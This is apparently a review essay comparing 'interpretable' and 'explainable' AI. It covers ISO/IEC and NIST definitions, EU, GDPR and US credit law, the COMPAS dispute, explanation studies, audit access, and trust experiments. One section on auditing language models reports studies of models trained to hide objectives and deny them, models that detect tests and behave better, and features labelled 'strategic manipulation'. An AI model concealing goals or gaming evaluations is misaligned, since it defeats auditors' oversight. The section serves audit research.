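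The specification takes some of its definitions from ISO/IEC 22989, the general AI vocabulary published three years earlier (ISO/IEC, 2022), but it gives its own definition of explainability. Voting on a draft amendment to that vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1*, closed in November 2025. The amendment adds terms for generative AI, according to *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) from DIN, Germany's standards body.

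A draft of the specification that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 shows how the umbrella term was meant to work. An explanation is something one party expresses in a way people can understand, while an interpretation is the understanding a person reaches, either from an explanation or by observing the system. The draft reserves "intrinsic interpretability" for a model whose structure or content represents its decision process intelligibly. According to a note, a structure of millions of parameters usually doesn't qualify. This definition is close to Rudin's use of "interpretable", and the scorecard would meet it.

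The draft also splits "black box" into two terms. A closed box is a system whose outputs are all that outsiders can get, and an opaque box is one without intrinsic interpretability. If the lender kept its scorecard secret, the scorecard would be a closed box but would still be intrinsically interpretable. The black-box model would remain opaque even if the lender published every parameter, though it would no longer be closed. A law that forces disclosure can therefore open a closed box, but it doesn't make an opaque one interpretable.

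The draft lets an explanation express either a rationale or a justification, which could cause a lender trouble. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision, whatever actually caused it. "People with both problems often default" could therefore count as an explanation even if the model had refused the applicant for another reason. Miller distinguishes justification from explanation, and American credit law in effect does too, because it requires the reasons given to be the real ones.

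### "Interpret" and "explanation" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses both words without defining either. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has someone develop it, from the deployer, which uses it. A lender that buys its model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is usually both provider and deployer.

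Article 13 uses both "interpret" and "explain". It requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions. Where applicable, these must describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and must include whatever deployers need to interpret that output.

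Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and decide not to follow that output. It mentions the available interpretation tools and methods as something to take into account.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision affecting them on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

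The Act mostly uses "interpret" for professionals who work with an output and "explanations" for a person affected by the result. For example, a loan officer must be able to interpret an output of 0.80, and the applicant can ask for an explanation of the refusal of her loan.

Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output, not the model itself. The text doesn't support reading "interpret" as Rudin does. If courts read it that way, the article would require models that people can follow by reading them, and lenders would have to give up black boxes. Article 14 also refers to interpretation tools, which a fully readable model would have little need for. NIST's definition of interpretability also concerns the meaning of an output in context, so it is a better guide to the Act than most machine-learning definitions.

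Graziani and colleagues describe a similar mismatch over the word "transparent". In EU legislation it means giving people meaningful information about the logic of a system, while developers often mean that someone can follow the system's mechanics. If asked about a transparent car, developers would think of how pistons combine to make an engine, and legislators would think of what the driver can find out about starting, stopping and steering.

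The high-risk duties for listed uses such as credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate to 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14, so the postponement may not cover it.

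Whether the Act applies can depend on how a model was made, however interpretable or explainable it is. The Act covers AI systems, and software that only carries out rules written by people doesn't count as one. The scorecard may therefore fall outside the Act if the lender's staff chose the 3 and the 2 themselves, but the lender would have a much weaker case for this if a training procedure found the same two numbers.

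### A court explains "the logic involved"

Article 15 of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already entitles European applicants to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The article is binding, but it doesn't use the word "explanation". Broniatowski presents the GDPR as requiring an explanation of automated decisions, and quotes Recital 71. A recital is part of a law's preamble and creates no right by itself, so lawyers argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed.

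The EU Court of Justice ruled on those words in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile-phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she wasn't creditworthy enough according to an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

The Court held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A lender that explained a refusal by sending the applicant every parameter of its black box would therefore break the law as the Court reads it, even though this would count as an explanation by Erasmus and colleagues' standard.

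The Court suggested it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. With either model, the lender could tell its applicant, "We would have approved you if you had had only one of these two problems." An attribution of 0.40 and 0.30 would help her less, because it would mislead her about the risk she would face with only one problem.

Her sentence still leaves out how the black box computes its numbers. The Court's phrase "actually applied" suggests that an explanation must be faithful, but a lender can follow the Court's suggestion about changed data using only inputs and outputs. The ruling doesn't resolve this tension. With two features, the lender can check all four combinations and be certain that its statement is true, but with thirty it would have to choose which changes to report.

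Firms often respond to such requests by citing trade secrets. The Court did not accept this as an automatic excuse. A firm that thinks the information contains a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's and decides how much she can see. An official may therefore be able to inspect the model even when the customer can't.

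### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets an applicant learn why a lender refused her credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons and, in the wording that Broniatowski quotes, to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". American law uses neither "interpretable" nor "explainable" for refusals of credit.

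He cites this law as one of several that require "explanations or interpretations", but it doesn't fit neatly under either of his definitions. The reasons have to match what the model did, as an explanation does, and make sense to an applicant who may know nothing about models, as an interpretation does.

The duty is narrower than the European one. Regulation B bars a lender from saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, but the official commentary doesn't require the notice to describe how or why a factor counted against her. The lender could list "missed payments" and "high debt" without giving the points, the limit or the fact that the two problems compound. The applicant would not learn that clearing either problem would have been enough to qualify.

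The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender whose model uses thirty features therefore has to choose which to report, and the commentary offers two methods for credit scores. The lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed or with all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant did worst by comparison.

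On the scorecard, the applicants who only just passed have missed payments but no high debt, so they have 3 points for missed payments and 0 for debt. The refused applicant has 3 and 2, so all of the difference comes from her debt. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the averages are 1.5 points for missed payments and 1 for debt. Compared with those averages, she is 1.5 points worse on missed payments and 1 point worse on debt, so missed payments come first.

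| Comparison | Missed payments | High debt | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard, people who only just passed | 0 | 2 | High debt |
| Scorecard, all applicants | 1.5 | 1 | Missed payments |
| Black box, people who only just passed | 0 | 0.50 | High debt |
| Black box, all applicants | 0.25 | 0.20 | Missed payments |

The last two rows show Shapley values with the matching baselines. Choosing between the regulators' two methods amounts to choosing a baseline, and this choice reverses the order of the reasons for both models. The order would hardly matter with only two problems, because the lender would report both, but with thirty features it would determine which reasons the applicant was told.

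Because the law requires accuracy, the faithfulness of an explanation is a legal matter. SHAP can attribute part of a black box's output to an address that the black box never used, as it did for the northern applicant. A lender that copied such a result into a notice would be naming a factor it had not scored.

### What the lender must hand over

| Rule | Key word | Who owes it to whom | With the scorecard | With the black box |
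|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | "Interpret" | Provider to lender | The card, what each line means and how accurate it is | What the risk means, how accurate it is and any tools for explaining it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | "Interpret" | Provider to the lender's staff, through the system's design | A total that staff can check by hand | A risk that staff can make sense of and overrule |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "Explanations" | Lender to applicant | The card's role and the two problems that led to the refusal | The model's role and the same two problems |
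| GDPR, Article 15 | "Logic involved" | Firm that makes the automated decision to applicant | The sum in plain words, or what would have changed the result | What would have changed the result, in plain words |
| Regulation B | "Reasons" | Lender to applicant | The factors that cost her most | The same, if the lender can show that the model used them |

The first three rows assume that the Act covers the scorecard. The GDPR row depends on how far the decision is automated. If a loan officer decides for herself, the GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 of the Act covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output. The lender can't avoid the GDPR by having someone sign whatever the model recommends. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a score as an automated decision in itself when a lender relies heavily on it.

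The lender can comply with all five rules using either model, but the scorecard makes it much easier. The lender's staff can copy the reasons from the card and be sure they are right. With the black box, they need a separate method to find the reasons, someone has to choose the baseline, and the lender needs evidence that the result describes the model. A customer who doubts the answer could also press the lender for that evidence.

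### Whether a duty turns on the word

These credit rules give a lender the same duties whether its model is "interpretable" or "explainable". The duties depend on who is asking, what they need to know and how accurate the answer must be. Regulation B uses the word "reasons" and the GDPR uses "logic", while the Court described a right to an explanation even though the text of that right doesn't contain the word. The closest to an exception is Article 13 of the AI Act, which uses "interpret", but the rest of the sentence shows what the provider has to enable.

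In 2026, Illinois adopted an audit law for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Whether auditors must check for interpretability or explainability depends on that law's wording, not on the credit rules.

The choice of word is riskier in a contract. If the lender orders a system with "explainability" as NIST defines it, the supplier could meet the requirement with a technical manual. A lender that has to explain its decisions to applicants should instead specify ISO/IEC's definition and name the applicants as the audience.

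## Does the distinction change what an audit can establish?

Suppose a regulator doubts the lender's reasons for its refusals and orders an audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines AI audits as structured evaluations that identify risks and improve transparency by assessing how well models and methods meet specific requirements. An applicant only needs to understand her own case, but an auditor has to reach conclusions about all of the lender's decisions and defend those conclusions if they are disputed.

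### Three kinds of evidence

The auditor can read the model, look at post hoc explanations of its outputs, or test its behaviour by submitting made-up applications and examining real applicants' records. Suppose she wants to know whether an applicant's address can change the result. She can find out by reading the scorecard, which has no line for addresses, and her answer holds for every applicant, including kinds nobody has thought of.

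The black box with two features needs only four tests. But suppose the lender has one with thirty yes-or-no features, and a fault that affects only applicants with one particular combination of ten answers. If she makes up applicants by choosing every answer at random, 1 in 1,024 will have that combination. The chance that 1,000 such tests miss the fault is (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 38%. If the fault depends on twenty answers, the chance is more than 99.9%. Casper and colleagues note more generally that queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can rule out all failures without further assumptions.

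Explanations could shorten an auditor's search. If an attribution gave a large share to the applicant's branch, she would know what to test next. But SHAP can give a share to an address that the model never uses, so she should treat an attribution as a lead and check it.

| Question | Reading the scorecard | Explaining the black box | Testing the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the address change the result? | Settles it | Suggests where to look | Can show that it does, but seldom that it never does |
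| Would this applicant have passed without her debt? | Settles it | Depends on the baseline | Settles it with one query |
| Does the lender refuse more people from one neighbourhood? | Can't show it | Can't show it | Shows it, if the lender hands over its records |
| Would the people it refused have repaid? | Can't show it | Can't show it | Can't show it directly, because the lender never lent to them |

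For the last two questions it makes no difference whether the model is readable.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a secret risk score used by US courts, is an example of a model that outsiders have to audit without being able to read it. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and claimed that COMPAS was biased against African-Americans. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reply to two parts of that analysis.

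One part of ProPublica's analysis compared error rates and found that, among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had labelled a larger share of African-Americans than of white people as high risk. The other part was a logistic regression that predicted the score from race, age, criminal history and other factors. Race had a large coefficient, and ProPublica concluded that being African-American raised a person's score even when the other factors were equal.

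The regression is a surrogate model, so ProPublica had to assume a form for it, and it assumed that the effect of age follows a straight line. Documentation from Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, also indicates this. Rudin and colleagues found a way to check the assumption without the formula. According to the documentation, COMPAS adds up two age variables and several questionnaire-based subscales, and only the age variables can lower the score. The lowest score at any age should therefore belong to someone with no earlier arrests and the least risky answers to everything else. If the data include such people at most ages, their scores show the effect of age alone and should lie on a straight line if the assumption is right.

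The lowest general scores, before conversion to the ten-point scale that courts see, lie on a curve. They fall by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

Treating a curve as a straight line can make race seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose a score uses only age, and gives 9 points at age 20, 5 at 30 and 3 at 40. Suppose also that everyone in one racial group is 20 or 40, and everyone in the other is 30. An analyst who assumes a straight line could fit the formula

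15 − 0.3 × age − 1 if the person belongs to the second group

This matches every score exactly, since 15 − 6 = 9, 15 − 12 = 3 and 15 − 9 − 1 = 5. The analyst would conclude that race is worth a point, although the score never uses race. The groups in Broward County overlapped in age much more than this, but the median age at assessment was still 27 for African-Americans and 33 for white people.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score, with and without race as an input. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the typical error was 0.533 without race and 0.524 with it, and other methods gave similarly small differences. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

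Rudin and her coauthors make a better case against ProPublica's inference than for this conclusion. They had no data on the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and substance abuse, which they expected to correlate with race. Adding race hardly improved their predictions of the COMPAS score, which is evidence against a strong link between the two, but much of the score remained unexplained. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS can verify their hypotheses. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) says that ProPublica's findings "were not validated", but two of the three works it cites for this are a later version of Rudin's reply and the company's own rebuttal.

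### What the formula would have settled

If Northpointe had published the formula, anyone could have seen whether race is an input and how age affects the score. They could also have seen how much the score rises if a person says it is hard to find a job above the minimum wage, which is one of the questions.

A published formula would also let people check individual scores. Rudin and colleagues list people who received the lowest possible score for violence despite long records, including one with 40 earlier charges. Someone may have entered their data wrongly, or COMPAS may give little weight to such charges, and outsiders can't tell which. One prisoner noticed a mistake on his form only after he was denied parole. He could not show that the mistake had changed his score, because he did not know how it was calculated.

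These problems come from secrecy more than complexity, since a patient person with the formula could probably check the sum.

Even with an interpretable model, the question of fairness would have remained. To show this, Rudin and colleagues use a one-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. In the Broward County data, its false positive rate, the share of people it flags among those who are not arrested, is about 10 percentage points higher for African-Americans than for white people, because the African-Americans in the data tend to be younger. Everyone can see that the rule doesn't use race and still disagree about whether a court should use it.

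Rudin and colleagues also reject ProPublica's comparison of error rates because it doesn't account for age or criminal history. That is a good objection to using the comparison as proof that COMPAS penalizes people for their race. But the difference in error rates is real whatever formula COMPAS uses, because the comparison requires no assumption about the formula. A court can learn from it which people the mistakes harm, but not why.

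### Looking for a fault nobody suspects

ProPublica had a definite suspicion, but auditors often don't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help auditors find a spurious signal they don't already suspect. A spurious signal predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task. They imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects knee arthritis in X-rays using a hospital's tag, and who doesn't know that it uses the tag.

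The experimenters planted such faults themselves so that they would know the right answer. For instance, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained a model to estimate bone age. They also planted a striped pattern and a blurred background, and used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs for other tasks. They counted the bone-age model as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays made it switch to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and a model as sound if none of the planted signals had such an effect more than 10% of the time.

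They tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attributions highlight pixels, TCAV (developed by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues) tests for a concept the user chooses, and the third kind ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction.

Attributions worked fairly well when the tag was in the image and the user knew about it. On the bone-age task, the similarity between the highlighted pixels and the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, where 1 is a perfect match and two unrelated photographs score below 0.005. But models that did not use the tag got similar highlights, with scores between 0.46 and 0.61, so an auditor who sees a highlighted tag can't conclude that the model relies on it. All the attribution methods did poorly with the blurred background.

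A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared faulty and sound models' attributions for such images and concluded that the attributions did not reveal the fault. But on the bone-age task, the similarity between the two models' attributions was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four attribution methods. That is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the attributions did look different. An auditor usually can't make this comparison, though, because they have no sound copy of the model.

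Their study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, is more direct evidence. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The experimenters warned some of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
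|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Pixel attribution | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the faulty model 3 instead of 4. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Only those who received a warning and saw TCAV explanations rejected it. People who saw the ranking of training images gave sound and faulty models the same rating.

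*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post hoc methods may be effective at detecting unknown spurious signals. It proposes a way to measure how well any type of explanation does this. Both papers can be right, because explanations of faulty and sound models may differ measurably without a person noticing the difference or knowing what it means.

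The type of data probably matters as well. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find that their newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", which any reader could see had nothing to do with religion. A blurred background is less obvious. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images, and they cite work on text in which success depended on the task and the signal.

### When explanations disagree

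An auditor who plans to trust whatever several explanation methods agree on may find that they disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

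The interviewees mostly ignored the exact numbers, because different methods measure different things. They looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and the direction of their effects. Krishna and colleagues based measures on these comparisons. Feature agreement is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. Suppose one explanation of a refusal lists missed payments, high debt and a short time in the job, and another lists high debt, missed payments and a recent move. Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 2/3, but rank agreement is 0.

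They then applied six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on the German Credit data, which describe each of 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features, than on the COMPAS data, which have 7. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well on patches of images, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

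Explanation methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. This gives some support to Leblanc's view that explanations of simple models are more trustworthy, but methods can also agree when all of them are wrong.

Disagreement between methods also doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. The lender's attributions changed with the baseline, and each was the right answer to a different question. But an auditor may not know which question a given attribution addresses. In a separate survey, 14 people said they had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven had a personal rule for choosing a method, such as preferring the most recent, five had no way to decide, and two used some other measure, such as faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, therefore represents 12 of the 14 people.

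*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanations of the same model agree more. Developers may find that convenient, but an auditor would lose disagreement as a warning sign without gaining any evidence that the explanations are faithful.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

Developers who explain a model to themselves want the truth about it, but a lender that has to explain a refusal may not, because the applicant could use the explanation to challenge the decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial. They accept that post hoc explanations are useful for finding faults and for scientific discovery, but think the explanations are pointless or even harmful when the two sides have opposed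 interests.

Their main reason is that a complicated model has no single correct explanation. The lender can choose the explanation method, its settings and the people it uses for comparison, and nobody can show that a reasonable choice was wrong. The lender can also choose among models. In one of their experiments, linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but the SHAP explanations of a shared prediction could be quite different.

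Counterfactual explanations, which say what change would have reversed a decision, have the same problem. Using a common type of black-box model on the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. The EU Court of Justice has since suggested that a counterfactual explanation may be enough. All of the 100 or more explanations could be true, and the lender could choose the one least likely to be disputed.

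A dishonest lender could go further and make its post hoc explanations misleading, which researchers have repeatedly shown is possible. But the argument doesn't depend on dishonesty, because the ordinary choices already allow a wide range of explanations.

Bordt and colleagues add that an outside examiner can check an explanation only if she can query the model. They argue that the lender's explanations are then useless to her, because she can test the model directly for whatever worries her, such as different treatment of men and women.

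This claim may be too strong for a model with thirty features, where the auditor can test only a tiny fraction of possible cases and needs hints about where to look. She could produce those hints herself by running LIME or SHAP on the model. Bordt and colleagues allow that her tests might resemble explanation methods and insist only that she, not the lender, design them, so their objection is mainly to who produces the explanation.

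They expect readable models to be less open to this kind of manipulation, but know of no research that tests such models in adversarial settings. A lender using a scorecard can still choose among equally accurate cards and decide which of the applicant's problems to mention first, but it can't misdescribe the card to an auditor who has a copy.

### How much access to a large model?

Nobody can read a large language model the way they can read a scorecard, so auditors of these models argue about access instead. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access.

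| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs she chooses | Run test questions and try to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Search for failures with better guidance |
| White-box | All parameters and internal activity, and the ability to train the model further | Search more efficiently, study the internals, and bring out abilities that training has hidden |
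| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Trace faults to their sources and judge the developer's decisions |

Here "black-box" describes what the auditor is allowed to see, as "closed box" does in the ISO/IEC draft.

Suppose an auditor with access to a model's internals wants to know whether it panders to users' politics. She could query the model and look for examples of pandering. But she would have stronger evidence that it can't pander in this way if she could show that its internal activity doesn't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. This assumes that her test of the internal activity would find the distinction if it were there.

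According to Casper and colleagues, publicly available information in early 2024 indicated that external auditors of the leading models had worked mainly with black-box access. Developers worry that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could test the models through a restricted interface or at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors work on site at nuclear facilities. They base their case for more access on a review of other research, and concede that nobody has thoroughly analyzed a large network's internals.

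In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This supports giving auditors fuller access, but it doesn't show how much the parameters and the data each contributed, because the successful teams had both.

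*AuditBench* (2026) repeats the idea on a larger scale, with 56 language models. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it when asked. The auditor is an AI agent given different sets of tools. Tools for inspecting the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to write varied prompts. Its success also depended on how the behaviour had been trained into the model.

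That result may depend on how often the models state their biases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studies models with planted biases in clinical settings and tests whether an auditing agent can find each bias. The agent's success with black-box tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model stated its bias. Behavioural tests may therefore look strong in an experiment because the models tend to state the planted biases. A model that acts on a bias without mentioning it is harder to audit, and auditors would most want internal evidence in that case.

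Developers have begun to use such evidence in system cards, their published reports on a model's abilities and test results. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers both behavioural tests and the model's internals. A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and behavioural tests alone are poorly suited to revealing this. In some experiments, researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated and examined the effect on its behaviour in scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour.

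In its 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it "experimented with" attribution graphs and other internal methods as practical tools for investigating behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the methods used on the later Claude Mythos Preview, lists internal features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". People chose those labels, and an outside auditor would want to check them. The developer also decides what to examine and publish in these cards, so the cards have the weakness that Bordt and colleagues see in a lender's explanations.

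Researchers still disagree about which kind of evidence to rely on. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) states its position in its title. But it cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which simple methods steered language models better than sparse autoencoders did, though sparse autoencoders are a common tool for finding features inside these models. A regulator who considers behavioural tests inadequate therefore can't assume that methods for examining a model's internals are ready to replace them.

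### Asking for outcomes and access

One could argue that access to the model and to records of its results matters more to auditors than interpretability or explainability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system and works regardless of what is inside it. The paper leaves open when auditors need more, and notes that stronger access carries more risks. It also claims that black-box test results are guaranteed to be faithful to a system's behavior in practice. That is reasonable for the lender's black box, which gives the same risk for the same applicant whether or not it is being audited, but less so for a language model that can recognize a test and could respond differently.

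The COMPAS dispute largely supports this reply. ProPublica needed only scores and arrest records to compare error rates. Rudin and colleagues had to guess at the formula because they had no access to it, and they would have had to guess at a readable formula too if the company had kept it secret.

Outcomes and access cannot replace a readable model, however, when the auditor has to show that something never happens. If the regulator asks whether the lender's model ever uses an applicant's address, an auditor with the scorecard can read it and say no. An auditor who can only query a black box with thirty yes-or-no features would have to try more than a billion combinations to be equally sure. Unless she tries them all, she can say only that she found no case in which the model used the address. She could get a firmer answer by checking the list of inputs, which is readable even when the model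 is a black box. That would rule out the address itself, but not some combination of other features that reveals where the applicant lives.

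## Does the distinction change how far people trust a model?

A loan officer may have only a few minutes to decide whether to accept a model's recommendation. Developers often hope that a readable model or a good explanation will lead her to trust it. But trust can be a feeling or a way of acting, and a person can feel more trust without making better decisions.

### Feeling sure and deciding well

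Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose a model recommends approving or refusing each of 100 loan applicants, and 80 of its recommendations are right. A loan officer follows 70 of the right recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. She overrules the other 12 wrong ones, which gives the right decision because she can only approve or refuse. In total, she decides 70 + 12 = 82 cases correctly.

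The lender then adds explanations. She now follows 75 of the right recommendations and 13 of the wrong ones, or 88 in total instead of 78. She may well say that she trusts the model more, but she still decides only 82 cases correctly, 75 by following right recommendations and 7 by rejecting wrong ones. If the lender measured only trust, the explanations would look like a success.

Experimenters can calculate such totals because they choose cases with known answers, which a real lender doesn't have for the people it refused.

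### When trust is warranted

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, ask what makes trust in a model well founded. They say that a person trusts a model to keep a "contract", meaning whatever she counts on it to do, if she believes it can do so and accepts the risk that it won't. She may trust a model to predict defaults accurately but not to avoid discriminating by race, or the reverse. Trust requires risk under this definition, so an experiment that only asks people whether they trust a model with a trivial task doesn't measure trust.

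A contract can also cover only some cases. Suppose a credit model is right only half the time, but an explanation shows that it is usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about another. The loan officer can then trust it for the first group, although its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so a user who trusts a model because of its interface will often be trusting a good model. Her trust is still unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse. They suggest measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was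 warranted.

Warranted trust in a model can come from how it reasons or from how it has performed. Jacovi and colleagues call the first kind intrinsic. To have it, a person must understand the model's true reasoning and find that it agrees with her idea of good reasoning. Someone who knows nothing about sleep apnea can add up the points on a doctor's scorecard for it but can't tell whether the points are sensible, so reading the card gives her no intrinsic trust. The second kind, extrinsic trust, can come from test results, a record of past use or an expert's opinion.

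People can therefore have warranted trust in a black box with a good record, even without an explanation. An unfaithful explanation can't support intrinsic trust, however convincing it is, because it doesn't describe the model's true reasoning. If the lender presented its scorecard as an explanation of the black box and then replaced the black box with a worse one, applicants who relied on the scorecard would trust the new model just as much.

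Warranted trust and appropriate reliance can also occur separately. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted, as when a user trusts a good model because its interface looks polished. Warranted trust can also lead to inappropriate reliance. A loan officer's trust may rise and fall with the model's quality but always be too high, so that she follows too many wrong recommendations.

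Many people in the field describe explanations as a way to increase trust. Jacovi and colleagues would consider an explanation equally successful if it made people distrust an untrustworthy model.

### Following a model that people can read

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a readable model leads to better decisions. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, mostly to measure how well laypeople could estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. They recorded their main hypotheses in advance.

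In the first experiment, every participant with a model saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each and the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model differed. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and participants saw either its formula or a black box. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

Participants first guessed what the model would predict, a test of forward simulation. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, as the experimenters expected. But they did not follow it significantly more closely than other people followed the eight-feature black box. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate on average than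 they were.

The experimenters also tested whether people would catch a serious mistake, using an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula overestimates its price because it adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which are of little use to the occupant. People who could see the model's formula corrected this overestimate less than people who saw a black box.

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Did people follow the clear two-feature model more than the eight-feature black box? | One-bedroom apartments with three bathrooms |
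|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | No significant difference | People corrected clear models less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | No significant difference | People corrected clear models less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated prices before they saw any model | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | Not compared | People corrected clear models less, but only without the warning |

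The third experiment used a measure called weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has moved halfway, so her weight of advice is 0.5. This measure distinguishes a person who changed her mind from one who agreed with the model all along. It also did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box.

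Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the formula gave them too much to look at. The fourth experiment fits this idea, but its warning told people to take the unusual combination into account, which might have helped them whatever the cause of their mistake. A complicated formula can't be the whole cause, since this experiment used only the two-feature model, which is about as simple as the lender's scorecard.

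In the first experiment, people said they were more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed both equally closely. The second experiment did not reproduce the difference in confidence, which may therefore have been due to chance.

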